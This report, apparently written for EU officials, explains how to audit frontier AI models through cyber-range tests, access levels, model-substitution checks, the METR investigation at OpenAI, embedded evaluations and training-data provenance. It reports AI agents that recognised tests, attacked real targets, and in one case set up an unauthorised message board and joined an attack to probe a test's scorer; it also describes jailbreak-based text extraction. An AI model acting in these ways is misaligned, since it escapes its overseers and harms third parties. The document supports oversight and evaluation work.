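| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

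However, AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. The test is therefore good evidence only about an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection was running, but no security team was there to respond.

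Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). That seems a fair reading, and it would worry the official more than a benchmark score would.

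### Why a model may do better or worse outside the test

Zero Energy surprised the people who built it, so auditors should be cautious about any claim that a model cannot do something. A model may fail because its testers used it badly. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools, more computing power or extra training. The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what the relevant attackers could do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit might have produced more than three successes. Engadget reports that AISI likewise regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum.

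Time limits have a similar effect. At the median pace, 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra would take almost 20 days if done one after another. The 300 runs needed for a limit of 1% would take over 500 days and cost about $129,000. Testers can run many copies at once if the company gives them enough capacity, but a team with a few days and a small allowance will have to draw conclusions from a handful of long runs.

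An official needs tests with the safeguards on and tests with them off, because the two measure different risks. AISI disabled the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards in its 2026 tests, so the results suggest what someone could do with stolen weights or a working jailbreak, not what a customer could do with the public version. Tests with the safeguards on are closer to ordinary use, but their results go out of date as soon as the company changes a filter. A company that offers only one kind of test should have to explain why.

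Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions a sceptical argument about such tests: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a reasonable warning against predicting disaster from a test score. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because safeguards may have held back attackers and because a rare disaster is unlikely in any given month.

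#### Models that recognise tests

A more awkward problem is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. The Code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and requires signatories to minimise that risk. A test environment can reveal a surprising amount. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

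AISI named this awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra. A model might behave better because it detects observers, or worse because the targets seem fake, so the true rate could be above or below 29.2%. The earlier incident on the live internet, although caused by other models, makes it hard to dismiss the result as a product of the simulation.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested. Suppose the Californian company's model recognised 400 of its 500 runs as tests and behaved well in those for that reason. Only the other 100 runs would be evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper limit for escapes would rise from 0.6% to about 3%. An auditor would also struggle to identify those 100 runs, because a model can respond to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning the clue in its written reasoning.

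Testers can remove clues, compare the model's behaviour with and without them, and use realistic tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the security company Irregular gave the model current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness. Realistic tests carry risks, though, as AISI discovered when its agents acted against real people. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

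These problems affect positive findings less. If the chatbot writes working ransomware even once, that shows it can, whether or not it recognised the test and however little time the testers had. The auditor still has to rule out cheating and faults like the misconfigured router, but she can often do that from the logs.

### Researchers without the company's permission

A researcher at a European university could run the ransomware exercise with an ordinary account and no contract, but she would be taking a legal risk. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company's monitoring may not distinguish her from a criminal. The company could close her account mid-study or threaten to sue. If her attack reached another user's data, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent could have done, she might also break criminal laws on unauthorised access to computers.

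In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour for outside red-teaming. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Under the technical one, companies would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, with some independent check on who qualifies. Software companies often make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

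Companies can reasonably worry that a criminal caught writing ransomware would claim to be a researcher. Independent reviewers could reduce much of this risk by registering projects in advance, though that would slow researchers down and might exclude people without a university post. A bigger weakness is that a company can waive only its own rights, so it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a hospital from suing if an agent has attacked its network.

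The official can still use an independent researcher's findings as a lead. The researcher no longer depends on the company's goodwill if the Commission appoints her as an expert under Article 92.

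## Access to the model, from public interface to employee-like access

When the Commission appoints a researcher under Article 92, it has to decide how much access she needs. With a customer's account, she can find out whether a Californian company's chatbot writes ransomware, but not whether the model ever escaped during the company's 500 test runs, because the record of those runs is on the company's servers.

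### What each kind of access can answer

Testers call access "black-box" if it covers only a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if it includes the weights and internal states. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company built and uses the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results. Companies can also grant many intermediate forms of access.

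| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the chatbot, as sold, write working ransomware? | Whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer |
| Interface without safeguards | What could someone do with a jailbreak or stolen weights? | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Raw reasoning and logs | What did the model do in the 500 runs, and what reasoning did it write down? | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
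| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Does a dangerous ability return after a little retraining? | Where the ability came from |
| Weights and internal states | Does the model register internally that it is in a test? | Which data or decisions caused this |
| Hosting infrastructure | Do customers get the model that the auditor tested? | What the staff knew |
| Staff and internal documents | Did anyone notice an escape, and what happened next? | What nobody wrote down or will admit |

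The table is ordered roughly from what companies give away to what they guard, but an auditor does not have to work through it in that order. To check the claim about the 500 runs, she would learn far more from the logs than from the weights.

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text, or raw reasoning, can contain a reference to a rule followed by a decision to break it. But Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasons often do not match what produced its answer. Auditors can therefore treat raw reasoning as a lead, and sometimes as strong evidence, but they can't assume it shows how the model reached its answer.

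### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much. Some of their premises are better supported than others.

A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. If it misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular phrase, a tester is very unlikely to find that phrase by chance. With the weights, she can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output and use the results to search for failures. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. This shows that weights are useful, but also that an auditor without them can use attacks developed on other models.

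An outsider also can't test the parts of a system separately, so she can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

A developer who learns the test questions can game the audit by correcting the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Deeper access makes this harder but not impossible.

The claims about reading a model's internal states are less certain. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect suspicious answers, but one with access to the internal states could train a simple program to detect whether they encode that a user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't tell, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the program may also fail because it is a poor detector. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such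 methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a whole large model this way.

The case for outside-the-box access, such as access to company documents and training data, seems stronger than the case for access to weights, for practical reasons. Auditors can learn from documents which tests the company has already run and where it took shortcuts. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, which they could not have located by querying a finished model.

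The paper's fairly modest conclusion is that auditors should state what access they had, and that stricter scrutiny requires more access. Later evidence supports this. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment covered only one artificial model and four teams, and much of the success depended on the training data, so it provides little evidence about the value of access to weights alone.

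*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and considers when an auditor needs more, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. However, it overstates the reliability of query results when it calls them "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and the company may be serving customers a different model from the one the auditor queried.

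### Leaks and costs

Companies object that an auditor with access to the weights could leak them, accidentally or deliberately. Anyone who obtained them could then run the model without any safeguards, so a leak could also harm the public.

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can use a model's weights without holding a copy. The company can run her analysis on its own servers and return only the results. She can develop her tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. Or she can work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would restrict how she uses what she learns. The paper adds that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

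With remote access, some results that look harmless allow a recipient to reconstruct the model's weights, so somebody has to review the auditor's requests. If the company alone reviews them, it can refuse a test it finds awkward on security grounds. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which someone adjudicates such objections. Three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, a group whose business is testing models and which gains from wider access, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

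For routine checks, cost is a better objection to deeper access than secrecy. A secure room requires staff and equipment, and few regulators employ the specialists needed to read a model's internal states. An ordinary account is enough to test a claim that a model will not write working ransomware, because a single example would disprove it.

### What the Commission can require

Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the procedural law of July 2026, turns these choices into a legal order. When the European Commission requests access for an evaluation, its decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. It can include:

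- programming interfaces and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The list may include every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the words "not limited to" allow the Commission to ask for more. The official still has to show which question each item would help answer. She could justify requesting the weights to study whether the model recognises when it is being tested, but hardly to count how often the chatbot helps with ransomware.

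The Commission can set minimum performance requirements for the connection to the model, including response time and the volume of requests it must handle. Otherwise, a provider could comply on paper with a connection too slow for anyone to finish a test. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. A low cap on requests or a filter that blocks every question about malware could well breach this rule. Requiring evaluators to work in a secure room probably would not, unless the room lacked the tools they needed.

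The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track its access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Signatories of the Code of Practice have already promised not to store evaluators' prompts without permission, but Article 2 also applies to companies that never signed. Logs help a company notice when an agent attacks a real system, as AISI's agents did, so with logging off, the evaluators would need their own monitoring. They also can't easily confirm that logging is off unless they can see the servers.

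Providers could argue that the Commission has used Article 2 of the procedural regulation to widen its own powers, because Article 92 of the AI Act mentions programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not model weights. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because the quoted phrase is broad and the Act requires the Commission to set the detailed arrangements.

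Article 2 covers access to the model and does not mention interviewing staff or reading their messages. The official can request existing documents under Article 91 and question the company in a structured dialogue, but she can't use Article 2 to interview an engineer of her choice.

### Whether the tested model is the one Europeans use

The evaluators test the model through a connection that the company set up for them, and customers may get a different version. Companies update their models, send easy questions to cheaper ones, and compress the weights to save computing power (quantisation). A dishonest company could also reserve a better-behaved version for the regulator's account.

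Evaluators can check for such differences with a two-sample test, which compares two sets of outputs and asks whether they plausibly come from the same source. It could work like this:

1. The evaluators choose 25 prompts that allow many different answers, such as the opening of a story to continue.
2. They send each prompt ten times through the company's test connection (A) and ten times through ordinary accounts bought in Europe (B), with the same settings. That gives 500 replies.
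3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, they calculate a similarity score, for example the share of positions at which both have the same character.
4. They average the scores for pairs within A, pairs within B and mixed pairs. The gap between the two sources is *s*(A,A) + *s*(B,B) − 2*s*(A,B). Statisticians call this the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If the sources are identical, it should be close to zero.
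5. They shuffle the labels A and B at random among the replies to each prompt, calculate the gap again, and repeat this 999 times. The shuffled gaps show how much difference chance alone would produce.

Suppose the averages are 0.42 within A, 0.40 within B and 0.36 for mixed pairs. The gap is 0.42 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.36) = 0.10. If only eight of the 999 shuffles produce a gap at least that large, the probability of such a result when the sources are identical is (8 + 1)/(999 + 1), or about 0.9%. The evaluators would have good reason to ask the company for an explanation.

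Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tried this approach in 2024 on companies that host Meta's open Llama models, comparing the hosts' replies with those from Meta's released weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test detected a changed model about 77% of the time in the median case. Of 31 commercial services, 11 produced outputs that differed from those of the original model.

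That is a high share, but a difference isn't proof of deception. A host may have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software. The chatbot on a company's website usually has hidden instructions that the bare model lacks, so evaluators must reproduce those instructions or run the comparison through the developer interface instead. Gao and her colleagues had the original weights as a reference, but for a closed model, evaluators would need the Commission's powers to get a reference.

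Substitution is much harder to detect when a company sends only some of its customers' requests to another model. If that fraction is *q*, the gap shrinks to *q*² of its full size. At 10%, only 1% of the gap remains, and the evaluators would need about a hundred times as many replies to find it. In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues found that subtle or occasional substitution is hard to detect from text alone. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word are more revealing, but many companies don't provide them.

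The official can also use her legal powers, with little effort, to ask the company to state in writing which model versions it serves in the EU and how they differ from the one under test. A false answer can bring a fine, and the two-sample test gives her some chance of catching it.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A company can offer stronger evidence by running the model on chips that support attestation. Such a chip contains a secret key. When the server starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software, which can include the weights, and signs it with the key. The evaluators check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the model they tested. If a single weight has changed, the fingerprints won't match.

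Secure mode now adds only modest computing overhead. In 2024 researchers at Phala Network measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Setting up a whole fleet of servers this way takes more work, and attestation of one server does not cover requests that the company sends to another.

The hardware may also be hard to trust. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from secure processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server. That requirement offers less protection in an audit than against outside hackers, because the company under audit often controls the building.

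A company can use cryptography instead of a chip to prove which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated the answer. Anyone can verify the proof, and a company that used a different model would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid one.

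Proofs are still slow to produce. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 100 answers would take 25 hours, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. Evaluators could use proofs for spot checks if the company had to commit to its answers before learning which ones they would check. Proving every answer given to every customer is impractical for now. Proofs and attestations can identify a model but cannot show that it is safe.

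### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 shows what outsiders can learn from a company's internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

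The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

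OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators also spoke with nine researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers.

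METR concluded from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. A tester with only a public account could not have established this.

METR also checked whether the records were complete. For its first two visits, it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted the gap, OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With the extra time, METR also corrected misreadings. Until the third visit, it had thought that a recurring term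 in the messages referred to a project phase, when it was an agent's name.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR used AI agents to read them, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the speed limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take about 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. The Commission's power to set minimum performance matters because of such differences. Relying on AI agents also weakened the review, because they made errors that METR missed for some time and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

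METR could not explain how the behaviour arose. To find out, investigators would need to run the model in similar situations and look for earlier incidents in its training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to do both, as well as read complete transcripts and interview staff. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model changes.

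OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR states at the top that any redaction important to its conclusions is noted in the text. Readers can therefore trust the findings on the agreed questions more than OpenAI's account alone, but they have to look elsewhere for a judgement on OpenAI's security.

The Commission could in principle have demanded more. Article 2 does not limit the Commission to what employees can use, so it could ask a provider to reactivate a model. OpenAI would probably answer that this was a research model it never intended to release, and that the AI Act doesn't cover it.

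### From a visit to an embedded team

The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It cites a white paper by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets out minimum conditions for such work. It also suggests Apollo Research's principles as an example of what a proposal could cover.

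In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI says the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These include source code, training data and intermediate versions of models.

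Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study models' internal states during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

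| | METR's investigation | Transluce's pilot | Apollo Research's pilot | Article 2 of the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Six weeks | Four months | As the Commission decides |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Selected public and unreleased models | Up to employee level or beyond, including weights |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Researchers who can give context | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved | No power to interview |
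| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the team members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the gaps in its access. It can't publish results on internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

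Critics think the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a problem discreetly would surely hesitate. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be the closest thing to an audit.

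OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request a formal statement from OpenAI about something they heard informally. Apollo Research may report a refusal to give one. This safeguard is useful, but OpenAI still decides which conversations become evidence. The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, though it is much more than outsiders had before.

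The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. The workshop's questions closely match the disputes over OpenAI's pilots: which logs and internal models evaluators should see, who settles disagreements about scope, and on what grounds and for how long a provider may delay publication. The Office also asks whether providers should warn evaluators about new training methods. If it turns the answers into guidance, officials could compare a company's arrangement with a public standard instead of its chief executive's promise.

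### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

All of these arrangements depend on an invitation from the company or an appointment by the Commission. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers the right to apply to a national regulator for access to a very large online platform's internal data if they want to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

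Article 40 also requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. The Commission enforced this duty in December 2025, when it fined X EUR 120 million for three breaches of the Act. One breach was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting public data automatically, and the other two concerned X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. The decision came about two years after the Commission opened the case, even though the posts at issue were public. A dispute over access to model weights is unlikely to be resolved faster.

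A university team could use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to study how Grok's images spread on X, but the AI Act gives researchers no comparable right of access to a model. To examine the model that made the images, the team would need xAI's consent or an appointment from the Commission.

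## Provenance checks on training data, models and outputs

A provenance check establishes where something came from. In AI, it can show what data a developer trained a model on, whether the developer built the model from someone else's, and whether AI made a particular text, image or recording. Some of these checks require only the access the public already has.

Suppose a Danish newspaper suspects that the Californian company trained its model on the paper's articles. A competitor claims that the model is a retrained copy of a Chinese one. Meanwhile an anonymous article about a Danish minister is spreading online, and an editor wants to know whether the company's chatbot wrote it. Each question needs its own evidence, and each has a different legal basis:

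| Question | Rule in the AI Act | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| What was the training data? | Copyright policy and public training-data summary (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones |
| Does the model derive from another? | No general ban on derivation, but it affects who counts as the provider | Whoever counts as the provider of the modified model |
| Did AI make this output? | Machine-readable marking (Article 50) | Providers of AI systems that generate content |

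### The copyright duties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of Article 53, which requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs from data mining. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that right. Newspapers usually reserve it in robots.txt, a file that lists pages that crawlers should not visit.

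An auditor can check whether the company followed its policy without analysing the model. If the newspaper opted out on 1 March and the company's logs show its crawler collecting articles on 10 April, she can report a breach of the policy. Even if the logs show no collection after the opt-out, the company may still have obtained the articles through a public dataset or a copy on another site.

Since the AI Office will not check individual works, the newspaper would have to investigate its own case or go to court.

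### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the articles. The auditor should look for near-copies as well as exact matches, because developers clean and cut up documents before training. Anyone can do this for a few fully open models. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMoTrace, which matches the output of its Olmo models to passages in their training data within seconds.

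The auditor of a closed model depends on the company's archive and equipment. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, its lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased search results on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folder structure, so the experts had to repeat about a week's work.

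A dishonest company could also remove problematic files from the archive before showing it to the auditor. She can compare the archive with the training logs, which may record the files that the software loaded, and compare its size with the figure in the technical documentation. If the documentation gives 15 trillion tokens and the archive holds 13 trillion, she can ask for the missing 2 trillion.

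### Extracting memorised text

Outsiders can sometimes recover training data from a finished model, because models memorise some passages, especially those that appear many times in the data. A tester can give the model the start of a passage, ask it to continue and compare the result with the original.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested open-weight models on books and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The models had not memorised most books. In January 2026 some of the same researchers reported tests of commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word after a jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without one. GPT-4.1 reached 4% before it refused to continue.

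The low figure for GPT-4.1 does not show that OpenAI left the book out of its training data, because a refusal hides whatever the model has memorised. A long, distinctive match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the tester has to turn off web search, or the model may be copying from a page it has just looked up. Even then, a match does not show which copy of the text the company used or whether it obtained that copy lawfully.

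### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court has accepted memorised text as evidence. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court largely ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT returned large parts of song lyrics almost word for word in response to prompts as simple as a request for the lyrics of a named song. OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the lyrics. The dispute was about whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of them. OpenAI argued that the models held only statistical patterns and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

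The court found the matching texts too long and complex to be a coincidence. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that the court accepted that comparing an output with the original can establish memorisation. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were stored. That helps outsiders, since nobody can yet identify the parameters that hold a particular song.

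Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the data-mining exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to copies memorised in the model. On that reading, a company could respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright if its model memorised a text. An auditor would therefore need to check the model for memorised text as well as checking that the crawler respected opt-outs.

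OpenAI has appealed the judgment, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), OpenAI says that the court misunderstood how models work and that they store no copies anyone can simply retrieve.

The regional court has since taken a similar view of Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on 31 July that the court had found Suno liable for damages. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared memorisation to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain the work. This view contradicts an English ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI, so the same extracted text may carry different legal weight in London and Munich.

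### Testing for single articles

Models retain too little of most articles they were trained on for a tester to extract the text. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so the tester calculates this probability for each article and flags any article whose probability is above a cut-off.

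A model may assign a high probability to a text because it was trained on that text, or simply because the text is predictable. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested methods that use these probabilities to identify training data. They ran the tests on open models with known training data and found that most methods did barely better than guessing. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a stronger method, which compares the model with many others trained with and without the text. In realistic conditions, the chance that the method ranked a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it was still below 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

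Error rates matter even more when few of the candidates are members. Suppose the newspaper submits 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. The test detects 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members:

- Of the 100 members, it flags 5.
- Of the 900 non-members, it flags 9.
- Of the 14 flagged articles, 5 are members, or about 36%.

An accusation based on any one flagged article would probably be wrong. If the false positive rate were cut to 0.1%, about 85% of the flagged articles would be members, but the test would still miss 95 of the 100 members. An article that the test did not flag has a 9.6% chance of being a member, compared with 10% before the test, so the company could not use the result to clear itself.

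The false-positive rate is hard to measure because the tester needs articles that were certainly not in the training data but otherwise resemble those that might have been. Researchers have often used newer articles, which differ in the events and dates they mention. In 2024 Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed that simple programs could beat published membership tests on such data without using the model.

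### Testing whole datasets

A test that is useless on a single article can still work on a set of 1,000. If the company used all 1,000, the test should flag about 50. If it used none, the test should flag about 10 and would almost never flag 50 by chance.

Dataset inference relies on this effect. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined several membership tests and compared a suspect dataset with similar text that the developer had not used. Their method identified training data from different parts of the Pile, a public dataset, with no false positives. However, a court would surely want a stricter cut-off than theirs, which could in principle let chance alone flag up to one in ten unused datasets.

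The newspaper could use unpublished drafts for comparison, provided they resemble its finished articles. It could also write 1,000 similar nonsense sentences in advance, choose one at random and hide it in its web pages. A model that wasn't trained on those pages would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999. In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested such "copyright traps" on a small language model. Long traps became detectable only after about 1,000 repetitions, and even then not very reliably. A company that removes duplicate text before training might also delete the traps.

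These statistical tests usually need word probabilities, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model but often cannot get for a closed one.

### Proofs of training

If the Californian company says it never used the newspaper's articles, it has to account for everything it did use. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described how a developer could do this. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and commits to a record of the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and checks whether the result nearly matches the developer's next checkpoint.

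Such spot checks can easily miss a small amount of hidden data. If the company used secret data in 10 of the run's 1,000 intervals, repeating 10 random intervals gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat roughly a quarter of the training, which nobody is likely to pay for with a flagship model. Repeated runs on different hardware also give slightly different results, so the verifier must allow some tolerance.

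A company could in principle use cryptography to prove how it carried out a whole training run without revealing the data. Kaizen, a system presented in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps. For now, ordinary records are more practical evidence, and the company has to keep them from the start.

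### Whether one model derives from another

An auditor who has the weights of two models can compare them directly. Developers usually start training from random values, so independently trained models have unrelated weights, while a retrained copy's weights stay recognisably close to the original's. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

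Less careful comparisons can start disputes that nobody can settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of their weights. Huawei denied it. That figure means little until someone has measured the same correlation between models known to be unrelated.

If the suspect model's weights are secret, the original developer can look for a fingerprint. For example, it might train its own model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect model. A more recent method relies on the slightly stronger traces that models retain of text from late in training, so it needs no planted phrase. In 2025 Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the order of the original training data with the probabilities that suspect models assigned to it.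 They tested more than 40 retrained versions of open models, and in all but six the odds of such a match arising by chance were at most about 1 in 100 million. The method requires records from the original developer but none from the suspect company.

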